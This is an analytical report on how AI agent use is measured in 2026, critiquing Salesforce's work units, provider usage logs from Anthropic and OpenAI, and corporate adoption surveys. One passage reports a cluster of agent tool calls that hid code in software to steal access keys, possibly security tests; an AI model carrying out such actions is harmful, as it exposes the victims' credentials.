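Salesforce pointed investors to 7.2 billion agentic work units instead of revenue. Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* (2026) defines a unit as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent", and then describes it as a prompt processed, a reasoning chain completed or a tool invoked. Those are very different amounts of work. If a customer asks an airline for a refund, the agent might read the message, look up the booking, check the rules and issue the payment. This is one task to the customer, but counting the prompt, the reasoning and the three tool calls separately would make it five units.

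The total also includes work not done by agents. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* reports 232 million units for service agents in the quarter to April, about 15% of the 1.6 billion. Other units came from agents for employees and from Slack's AI features, which include search and file summaries. A file summary may need only one model call and no choice of actions, so it would not count as an agent's work under most definitions.

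Salesforce has changed the measure at least once. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that the company compared its 7.2 billion units with a restated 4 billion for the previous quarter, which it had put at 3.2 billion in August. Growth was 80% on the restated figure and would be 125% on the August one. The earlier totals don't quite add up either. Salesforce reported 2.4 billion units to the end of January and 1.6 billion in the next quarter, which makes 4 billion, but it gave the running total as 3.8 billion, a gap that rounding only partly explains.

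Salesforce introduced the unit as an improvement on counting tokens. Its executive Madhav Thattai told Axios that running endless loops in Claude Code would use up tokens and achieve nothing. This criticism is fair. Axios's *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) also reports that Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, nearly 19 times what Agentforce had processed from its launch to October 2025, but that does not mean they did 19 times as much useful work.

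But an endless loop that calls a tool on every turn would also seem to add work units. Axios makes the broader objection that Salesforce wrote the formula, defines the unit and controls the benchmarks, with no outside audit. The unit can show whether activity on Salesforce's platform is rising, but it is poor evidence of value. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reports that many customers doubted whether their data and organisations were ready for agents.

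### Figures from other providers

Anthropic's most quoted figure is its company-wide revenue. According to Kahn, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in March 2026 that revenue was running at $19 billion a year, up by $6 billion in February alone. That includes chatbot subscriptions and payments from developers who build their own software on Claude, so it does not measure Claude Code by itself.

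虎嗅网 reports that Codex had under a million weekly users in the first quarter of 2026, less than a quarter of Claude Code's number, which would imply at least a few million for Claude Code. However, OpenAI was already reporting 1.6 million users for Codex in early March, so the comparison must refer to the start of the quarter or be mistaken. It is reasonable to conclude that Claude Code was well ahead at the start of the year, but the comparison is too uncertain to calculate a user count from.

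Microsoft has 30 million paid seats for Copilot, according to Apps Run The World. A seat is a licence that an employer buys for one employee, whether or not the employee uses it, so the figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 35 million weekly users. Copilot is also largely an L1 product, at the bottom of the autonomy scale.

Comparable counts for Google, Amazon and the Chinese developers are hard to find. Provider figures also miss much of the use of open-source agents. OpenClaw, which became very popular in early 2026, is a free scaffold that people run on their own machines with whichever model they like. No company has a customer list for OpenClaw, though the model's developer may see the traffic.

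### One user, three sessions or 18 agents

Even with perfect figures from every provider, it would still be unclear what to count. If a programmer starts three sessions with a coding agent in one day, and an orchestrator in each session starts five subagents, that could count as one user, three sessions, or 18 agents.

| What is counted | Number | How it is worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | One person |
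| Sessions | 3 | Three separate jobs |
| Agents started | 18 | 3 × (1 orchestrator + 5 subagents) |
| Most agents running at once | 6 | If the sessions don't overlap |
| Tool calls | 360 | If each agent makes 20 |

After five such days, the programmer still counts as one weekly user but has started 90 agents. The same work would come to at least 1,800 in Salesforce's unit, which can count each tool call.

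These counts can also grow at different speeds. If the programmer had used a single agent per session in January and switched to teams by June, the number of agents would have risen sixfold while the number of users stayed at one. Some users may be making a similar shift. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* reports that more than 60% of Codex users now run more than one task at once at some point in the day, up from less than half in mid-April. Johnston and colleagues found that over 10% manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. So user counts probably understate the growth in running agents, though nobody can say by how much without knowing how many agents each person starts.

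Enterprise agents create the opposite problem. A bank might set up one agent that answers 10,000 customers in a day. Counting agents would give one, counting conversations would give 10,000, and counting the employees who use it might give zero.

Adding up different companies' figures would count some people and jobs twice. A programmer who uses both Codex and Claude Code appears in both companies' user counts. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that on 2 December Salesforce announced ChatGPTforce, a plugin that connects its customer data to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's always-on dots. A dot that updates a sales record through the plugin could raise the usage figures of both Salesforce and OpenAI.

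User counts also don't measure autonomy. Someone who approves every edit and someone who lets Codex run unattended for hours each count as one weekly user, and telling them apart requires activity logs.

### The forecast of 1.3 billion agents

The largest figure in circulation is a forecast by the market research company IDC that there will be 1.3 billion agents by 2028. Microsoft sponsored the study and cited it in November 2025 when it launched Agent 365, a product for managing an organisation's agents. Microsoft benefits if customers expect to have many agents, which is a reason to treat the forecast with caution but doesn't prove it wrong.

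A more serious problem is that the forecast's unit is unclear. Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI* (2025), which reports the forecast, repeats Microsoft's description of agents as "the apps of the AI era" but gives no definition from IDC. The forecast could cover agents that organisations have set up and kept, agents running at a given moment, or every agent that anyone starts.

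Whether 1.3 billion is a large number depends on what IDC meant by an agent. If IDC meant agents that organisations have set up, each of the 2.5 million businesses using OpenAI's products would need 520 of them to reach the total. If it meant every agent started, the forecast could be far too low. If all 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work started as many agents as the programmer above on three days a week, they would start 1.9 billion a week. Most surely start far fewer, but a modest number of heavy users could still start more than 1.3 billion well within a year.

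## What agents do in use: evidence from activity logs

Activity logs are a provider's records of each request, tool call and interruption. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed studies of their logs. In both, most people give agents short jobs and supervise the work, while a small group of heavy users assigns much longer jobs and runs several agents at once.

Some of this evidence is measured directly, such as how long an agent ran or how often a user interrupted it, and is fairly solid. The rest, including how hard a task was and whether the agent succeeded, comes from a language model that read and labelled the sessions, largely because privacy constraints keep researchers from reading them. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes its model's estimates of task length as directional, not exact. The same caution applies to the other labels.

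### How long Claude Code runs before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers two sets of data. The first is sessions from Claude Code, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The second is 998,481 tool calls picked at random from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same job, so it examined each tool call separately, along with the instructions and conversation that accompanied it.

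The main measure for Claude Code is turn length, the time from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anthropic's headline finding, that Claude Code is working on its own for longer, is true of a very small part of its use. Only one turn in 1,000 is longer than the 99.9th percentile. A typical session has about four turns, and if the average is similar, at most one session in 250 had a turn that long. Turn length stayed roughly level at nearly every percentile below the 99th.

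The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the mix of users changed as the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and that people moved from holiday hobby projects back to more tightly defined work. If the return to work shortened turns, hobby projects may also have caused some of the earlier rise, which peaked just after the holidays.

Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because faster models and subagents working in parallel can finish the same job in less time. A user who moved from one agent to a team could hand over more work and still appear in the data to be granting less autonomy.

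Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counts actions instead of minutes across about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes to over 100. Anthropic used Claude to list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who had made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). This split is closer to L2 on the five-level scale, where user and agent both plan, than to L3, where the agent does the planning.

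Prompts from users whom Claude rated as novices at the task led to about five actions each, compared with about 12 for experts. Experts usually give more precise instructions, which may let the agent do more before it needs help.

The follow-up leaves out non-interactive use, in which software starts Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard, though Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Non-interactive use probably includes much of the most autonomous work, so the typical session in the study is likely to be more closely supervised than the typical run of Claude Code.

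### Approvals and interruptions

During the February study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Users who approve each action have little need to interrupt, because the agent already waits for them at every step.

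Growing trust is a plausible explanation for the rise in auto-approval, but the most experienced users in the data are unusual. The auto-approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so a person had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. Someone that keen may have been willing to auto-approve from the beginning, so the rise could partly reflect who kept using the tool. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

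According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check has replaced most approval requests by default in new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August, so newer auto-approval rates won't be comparable with these.

Claude Code also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 12% of the time it stopped to request missing passwords or access. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude classified the reasons for both stops and interruptions, and the frequency of Claude Code's questions doesn't show whether it asked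 them at the right moments.

### A million tool calls from other companies' agents

The API data cover thousands of customers and many kinds of agent. Claude classified 80% of the tool calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It classified 73% as having some form of human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

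When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a tool call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled a person as involved when none was. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, it can't see what happens later in its customers' systems. If an insurance clerk reads every letter that an agent drafts before posting it, the API data may contain no sign of the clerk. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so the true share of tool calls with human involvement could be above or below 73%. It is safer to conclude that at least a quarter of the tool calls had no person visible in the material sent to Claude.

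Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Much of the difference probably arises because approving every step of a long job is impractical.

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of all actions, not of agents or jobs. If one agent makes 99 edits to a program and another sends a single email to a customer, only 1% of the actions are irreversible, but half of the agents have done something irreversible. Coding agents make many small, repeated edits, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in the sample, while no other field accounts for more than a few percent. The share of irreversible actions may therefore be low largely because so much of the work is coding, and it could rise as agents spread to sales or finance.

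Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Most groups had low risk. One of the riskiest, averaging 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, consisted of hiding code in software to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many such actions were security tests, but it could not distinguish tests from real attacks in the API data. It also could not tell whether agents that traded cryptocurrency were using real money. To protect privacy, Anthropic removed any group with too few customers, so a dangerous use by a single customer would not appear in the results.

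### What people ask Codex to do

Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need to complete requests made to Codex. The requests came from a random 0.1% of individual accounts, limited to users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

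These are shares of users who made at least one such request in a month, so they also rise if people use Codex more. If each request has the same chance *q* of being that long, a user who sends *m* requests makes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. If the kind of request had not changed, users would have had to send about 2.8 times as many to produce the rise at one hour, which is quite possible, and about 14 times as many to produce the rise at eight hours, which is much less likely. People probably started asking for longer jobs, although the estimates are of what they requested, not what Codex finished.

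Codex also spread beyond programmers. The table shows how far this went among personal account holders, business account holders and OpenAI staff.

| Measure, June 2026 | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Growth in non-developer users of Codex since August 2025 | 137-fold | 189-fold | 12-fold |
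| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who ran at least one "skill", a reusable set of instructions, in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The growth figures are so large partly because few non-developers used Codex in August 2025. "Non-developer" also refers to what someone mostly asks for, not their job, so a programmer who mainly uses Codex to write reports would count as one. The average legal user at outside organisations still got only 1.9% of their output tokens from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT. But the direction of change is probably right, because Anthropic found something similar in Claude Code, where writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20% of sessions between October and April.

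Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one tool, so about two in five turns with this agent product were just conversation. In ChatGPT, 21.9% of turns used a tool, but it has so many more users that it almost certainly handles more tool-using turns than Codex, though many of these may involve only a single web search.

The table also shows that only about a third of individual and organisational users ran several Codex tasks at once in the week before 11 June, which casts doubt on Axios's figure of over 60% of users during a day. The populations may differ, since people who use Codex on a given day are heavier users than those who open it once a week. Johnston and colleagues' figure is the better guide because they define running tasks at once as having two turns in separate threads overlap for more than 30 seconds.

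AI use varies as much among companies as among individuals. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the top tenth of firms by AI use generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Some gap is inevitable because the top group is selected for heavy use, but that selection doesn't by itself explain why the gap tripled.

### Sixty hours of agent work in a day

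According to OpenAI, by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of its Codex users regularly got more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which is possible only if agents run in parallel. Even if the work continued all night, 60 hours in a day means an average of 2.5 agents running at once, so at least three must have been running at some point. If the same 60 hours fell within a 12-hour day, the average would be five.

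The total for any single day is approximate because Johnston and colleagues assign a turn's whole length to the day it began. A turn that starts at 11 p.m. and runs until morning counts entirely towards the first day. For someone who regularly works this way, the hours wrongly added to one day roughly cancel those missing from the next. The total also includes pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses, for example while the agent waits for a test to finish.

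The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, and the 99th percentile was recently about 71 hours a day, or 28 times as much. Even the median employee is unusual, because OpenAI's staff have no limits on their use of Codex, get training in it and work alongside the people who build it. Johnston and colleagues present them as a preview of what other organisations may do once the obstacles are gone. But a law firm's obstacles may include client confidentiality and the need to check every citation, which would remain even if the software were cheap and familiar.

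### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI published two studies of its research staff in autumn 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, covers use up to mid-August. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, extends to October. OpenAI's use of "researcher" includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
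|---|---|---|
| Median daily agent use per researcher, at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile of daily use, at list prices | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |

*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports an October average of 5.7 workdays of agent work per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. In June, 71 hours was enough to put an employee in OpenAI's top 1%. Researchers use agents more than other staff do. Heavy users pull up the average, so the typical researcher probably got less than 46 hours. Still, running several agents at once had become normal among researchers, more than two thirds of whom averaged daily peaks of at least four.

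The dollar figures are what an outside customer would pay at list prices, which OpenAI doesn't charge itself. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes researchers as "burning up to $23,000 a day", but that figure is the 90th percentile, so a tenth of researchers used more.

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the growth rate from the same kind of valuation. The median rose fourfold between mid-August and October, which fits that estimate, but only 62% from September to October, which would mean doubling about every six weeks. Part of any increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

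The November study also estimates how often agents finished a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The results varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

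That variation makes the overall improvement hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents did only these two kinds of work and got no better at either. If monitoring went from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57%, about as much as the increase OpenAI measured. OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. Better models are very likely part of the explanation, but researchers learning which tasks to delegate could be a large part too.

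Anthropic has published a similar measure for its own research. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's rates of unaided success. It also rests partly on Claude's own ratings. Still, both companies found, using different methods, that agents took over much more research work during 2026.

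### Agents outside coding, and traces on the web

Nearly all of this evidence is about agents that began as programming tools. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) instead covers people who used Perplexity's browser agent. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, early users gave it a broad range of tasks, including shopping, travel, learning and job searches. Anthropic, citing the same study, notes that productivity and learning tasks were the most common. The dominance of software in Anthropic's logs therefore partly reflects its customers rather than agents in general.

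How well people can oversee an agent depends partly on the task. A programmer can test an agent's work before releasing it, but someone who asks an agent to book a flight may discover a mistake only after paying.

Each study so far uses records from a single company. Website logs could provide a broader view, since a shop's server receives visits from agents built by different companies. But a site would probably count agents that imitate Chrome as human visitors. Counting only agents that identify themselves would give a minimum for the total, and that count could rise just because more developers began to label their agents.

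Public code is somewhat easier to examine. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. This supports the providers' own figures, which also show rapid growth. The share doesn't measure how much of the code agents wrote, because a project counts even if an agent made only one change.

### Whether more agent activity means more output

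The median researcher at OpenAI generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but the amount of research they did surely grew by less. As Virtualization Review (2026) notes, the Codex paper doesn't directly show that productivity or software quality improved.

According to Johnston and colleagues, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows that large gains on individual tasks may lead to much smaller gains in final output, because people still have to do the later steps. Suppose a new feature takes two days to write and three days to review, test and release. An agent that writes the code ten times faster cuts the total from 5 days to 3.2, so the team can release about 56% more features in the same time.

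Provider data on output are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode, users of the mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes for colleagues to review). The mode may have increased their output, but busy programmers could also be more likely to turn it on. OpenAI found that its researchers each ran more experiments as agent use grew in 2026, but their available computing power had also grown significantly.

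Quality is another reason for caution. According to The Rundown AI, researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November study complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop". Yet when OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. People may exaggerate when answering a hypothetical question, but they probably wouldn't say this about a tool they found useless.

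### Whether agents could handle more freedom

Anthropic concludes in its February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It offers three pieces of evidence, and the first is the strongest.

The longest turns grew steadily, without a jump at each new model release. If the same model works alone for 30 minutes in November and 45 in January, it could presumably have worked longer in November too, so the limit must have been the users or the product rather than the model. But a long run isn't necessarily successful, and Anthropic doesn't report how often these turns ended well. The scaffold was also improving, so the agent may have become more capable even while the model stayed the same.

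The second piece of evidence comes from Claude Code's use by Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that agents can do better with less help than before, but not that they could have handled more freedom than users gave them. Better models would produce the same pattern even if users gave them exactly as much freedom as they could handle.

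Anthropic also cites the evaluation group METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. This comparison supports the conclusion only weakly, as Anthropic partly concedes. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. It is also the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and few people would leave an agent alone with an important job at that success rate.

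OpenAI's later data suggest that whether agents could be given more freedom depends on the job. Much of the human involvement was probably useful, since over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September study needed at least one intervention. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents perform poorly on research without a clearly defined goal. Agents could probably have more freedom in work like monitoring a training run, where they usually succeed and an engineer can check a false alarm. There is much less room for it in writing the code that serves a model to its users, where three in four attempts did not succeed without help.

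A direct test would assign similar tasks at random to agents with more and less freedom, then compare the results, including any damage the agents caused. Usage logs can't replace such a test, because people give agents the most freedom where they already expect them to succeed.

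## How far organisations have moved from trials to production: surveys and interviews

A provider's logs rarely show whether a customer is running a pilot or relies on an agent for daily work, so researchers and consultancies have asked organisations directly. In spring 2026, 40% of respondents at large companies in one survey and 53% in another said their company had gone beyond pilots. Among smaller companies the figure was about 22%, hardly changed from 2025. The most detailed study of agents in use, from 2025, found mostly short, tightly controlled processes with people checking the results.

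All of this is self-reported. The surveys are decent evidence that large companies are moving from trials to wider use, but poor evidence of exactly how many have done so.

### What deployed agents looked like in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in production and six with pilots, and ran an online survey that drew 306 responses from people who build agents. Only 111 respondents gave the stage of their system, and the main results cover the 86 of these systems that were in production or pilot. Pan and colleagues call all 86 "deployed", so a deployed agent in this study may still be a pilot.

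The study selected agents that organisations had already deployed, so it can't show what share of organisations deploy agents. The researchers recruited through their own networks, a Berkeley summit and course, and a meetup on agents in production, which probably attracted unusually keen teams. They describe their findings as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Every survey question was optional, so most results cover far fewer than 86 systems.

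| Result for deployed agents | Share | Number of answers or cases |
|---|---|---|
| Can run at most ten steps before needing the user | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Can run at most four steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| Mainly serve people rather than software | 92.5% | 67 survey answers |
| Use people to check quality | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Use more than one model | 59% | 22 survey answers |
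| Builders rank "core technical performance" first | 38% | 29 survey answers |
| Use off-the-shelf models without further training | 70% | 20 interview cases |
| Follow a structured workflow | 80% | 20 interview cases |

Even in a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points for the 68% figure and about 21 points for the 59% figure.

The ten-step figure is a design limit on how far a system can go before it needs its user, rather than a measure of what happened in typical runs. Prototypes and research systems in the full survey had looser limits, and Pan and colleagues conclude that teams tighten control as they approach production. But the study didn't follow any system over time, so the prototypes that reached production may simply have been the ones that already had tight limits.

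In the survey, 74% of systems used some human checking, which could include attacking the system to find its faults before release. The paper's abstract says that these systems "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could select every method they used, so their answers don't show which one they mainly relied on. A model was used to judge outputs in 52% of systems. In the interviews, every team that did this also used human reviewers, for instance by sending them answers on which the judging model's confidence was lowest.

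Most of the teams interviewed used models without custom training. Two said the models already did the job, and others found that custom training took a lot of work and had to be repeated when the provider changed the model. Seventeen of the 20 used proprietary models such as Claude, because the cost was small compared with the wages of the nurses or engineers whose time the models saved.

The main users were employees for 52% of the deployed systems and outside customers for 40%. Teams often started with employees because mistakes did less damage inside the company and a colleague could catch them. Two thirds of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which is acceptable when the same job takes a person hours.

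Pan and colleagues identify reliability as the main obstacle. Their survey is weak support for this, because "core technical performance" also covers scalability, speed and computing resources, and respondents chose the most important category rather than saying what had held the system back. The interviews are more convincing. Teams said they had to build their own tests from scratch, saw more errors as tasks became more complex, and struggled to connect agents to old software. Research from Princeton supports the interviews, finding that agents have become noticeably safer and better at judging their own chances of success but have made little progress on consistency.

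Teams got unreliable agents into production by limiting the damage the agents could do. Six teams allowed their agents to read data but not change anything. An agent for diagnosing outages, for example, writes a report and leaves the repair to an engineer. Three teams ran their agents in isolated copies of the real system.

### Several models are not several agents

The 59% is the share of systems that use more than one model, not the share that are multi-agent. Respondents gave the maximum number of "distinct models used together to solve a single logical task". A single telephone agent might use two models, one to write the reply and another to speak it. An orchestrator and its five subagents would count as one model if all six agents ran on the same version of Claude.

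Half of the teams interviewed combined models, mostly for reasons unrelated to coordination between agents. Some sent simple subtasks to a cheaper model. Others paired a general model with one trained for chemistry. One team kept an old model running alongside its replacement because the newer one could break the existing workflow.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, developers had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to complete each part, but it can't change the order or the goal. Some systems had more than 20 such subtasks. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked on a software migration, which ran in an isolated environment with rigorous tests.

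Many of these systems fall between an agent and what Anthropic calls a workflow. Survey respondents could include anything they would describe as an agent, "agentic" or an assistant, so a stricter definition would have excluded some of these systems.

The survey had no question about how many agents each system contained, so it doesn't measure how common multi-agent systems are. It found that only 7.5% of systems mainly served other software, including other agents, but that figure leaves out subagents working inside a system.

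### Why adoption surveys give different rates

One of the most quoted adoption figures comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) reports that 62% of respondents said their organisations were "at least experimenting with AI agents". PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* gives the sample as 1,993 people in 105 countries, surveyed in June and July 2025. The 62% includes organisations where a few people were trying out an agent as well as those that used agents throughout the business.

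McKinsey's next survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), separates these stages. It covered 1,719 people in May and June 2026.

| Stage of agent use | Large companies, 2025 | Large companies, 2026 | Smaller companies, 2025 | Smaller companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling in at least one business function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Piloting or experimenting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
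| Not using agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

(Large companies have annual revenue of at least $1 billion.)

Among large companies, the share scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points, while the share trialling them fell by ten and the share not using them fell by three. This pattern fits with companies turning trials into wider use, and it is the best survey evidence that they are. The headline figure, which is the share of companies of all sizes at least experimenting with agents, rose only from 62% to about 64%, so it does not show this shift.

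The 40% includes companies that are scaling agents in just one department. Only about a fifth of all respondents said their company was scaling them across the whole organisation. The comparison between years is fairly sound, because Tinkoff and colleagues say that the two samples were similar and that the 552 people who answered both surveys gave results in line with the full sample. They say this when discussing job losses, however, so they may not have checked the agent figures in the same way.

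The accounting and advisory firm KPMG surveyed 204 leaders of large US companies at almost the same time, and its *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) reports a higher "deployment" rate of 53%. That figure combines companies that are scaling agents (29%), orchestrating several agents across workflows (18%), and developing or implementing multi-agent systems (6%). A company that is still developing a system may have nothing in production. Without that last group, the rate is 47%, much closer to McKinsey's 40%.

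Differences in who answered could easily explain the rest. McKinsey surveyed people at all levels in 97 countries, while KPMG surveyed senior leaders in one country. KPMG's respondents were also more involved with agents, with 88% at least piloting them, compared with 73% of McKinsey's respondents at large companies who were at least experimenting. Deployment rates also vary widely by industry. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that only 19% of asset management and private equity firms had deployed agents.

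KPMG's survey series shows rapid growth over 18 months. According to CIO Dive, deployment rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 33% and then to more than 40%. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) reports 62% for the third quarter of 2026. McKinsey's figure from a year earlier was also 62%, but KPMG's is for large companies "deploying or developing" agents, a much higher bar than experimenting.

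Changes from one quarter to the next are less reliable. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) shows the share of companies piloting agents falling from 62% to 30%, apparently in a single quarter. If 62% were piloting at the end of 2025, at most 38% could have been deploying, which is less than KPMG had reported the quarter before. A different mix of respondents each quarter is a more likely explanation than companies withdrawing their agents and then bringing them back.

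The same problem affects KPMG's figures on multi-agent systems. Blake reports that adoption quadrupled, from 6% across 2025 to 25% in the third quarter of 2026. But the answers "orchestrating" and "developing" already added up to 24% in the second quarter. If the 25% combines the same two answers, the total rose by only one point between the two quarters. For the first quarter, KPMG's US survey found 9% of companies orchestrating several agents, while KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) found 27% across 20 countries. Respondents may understand "orchestrating" very differently, and some may count separate agents that never share a task.

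KPMG and McKinsey both advise companies on AI, and neither says it chose the companies it surveyed at random. National statistical offices typically sample businesses from a register that includes very small firms. A survey sampled this way would probably find lower rates of agent use, because the smaller companies in McKinsey's survey use agents much less than the larger ones.

### Letting agents change live systems

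A company can have agents in production and still require a person to approve what they do. The technology news outlet VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share allowing this, or planning to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

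The August survey had 140 respondents, but the 56% is a share of only the roughly 118 whose companies deploy autonomous agents. In that group, 32% already allowed specific low-risk agents or changes to go without review, and 24% were working towards allowing this. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

The two surveys used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, so the fall doesn't show that any company changed its mind. Plumb notes that people with the final say on buying AI made up 53% of the August group, up from 44%. This increase can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more willing than average to drop human review in both months. The share willing to do so also fell among them, from 88% to 61%.

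Even so, the companies surveyed in June and July probably differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, which is implausibly fast if the companies were otherwise alike. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share fully trusting automated tests nearly tripled over the same period. With changes this large, two monthly surveys are weak evidence of a trend.

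VentureBeat's June survey is inconclusive on this point. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* reports that 66% of the survey's 157 respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. If that figure includes companies without agents, it should be compared with 47% for August rather than 56%.

The monthly survey results are more consistent on one reason a company might want to keep a person involved, which is that an agent can pass internal tests and then fail a customer. In VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half of the companies surveyed in June had released an agent that did this. The share was just under half in July and 61% in August, though the August figure covers only companies that test before release.

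*Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that 98% of leaders would let agents change live systems on their own, "provided the right safeguards are in place". This wording can make leaders seem more willing than they are, because even those who think no existing safeguard is good enough could honestly agree.

### How many pilots last

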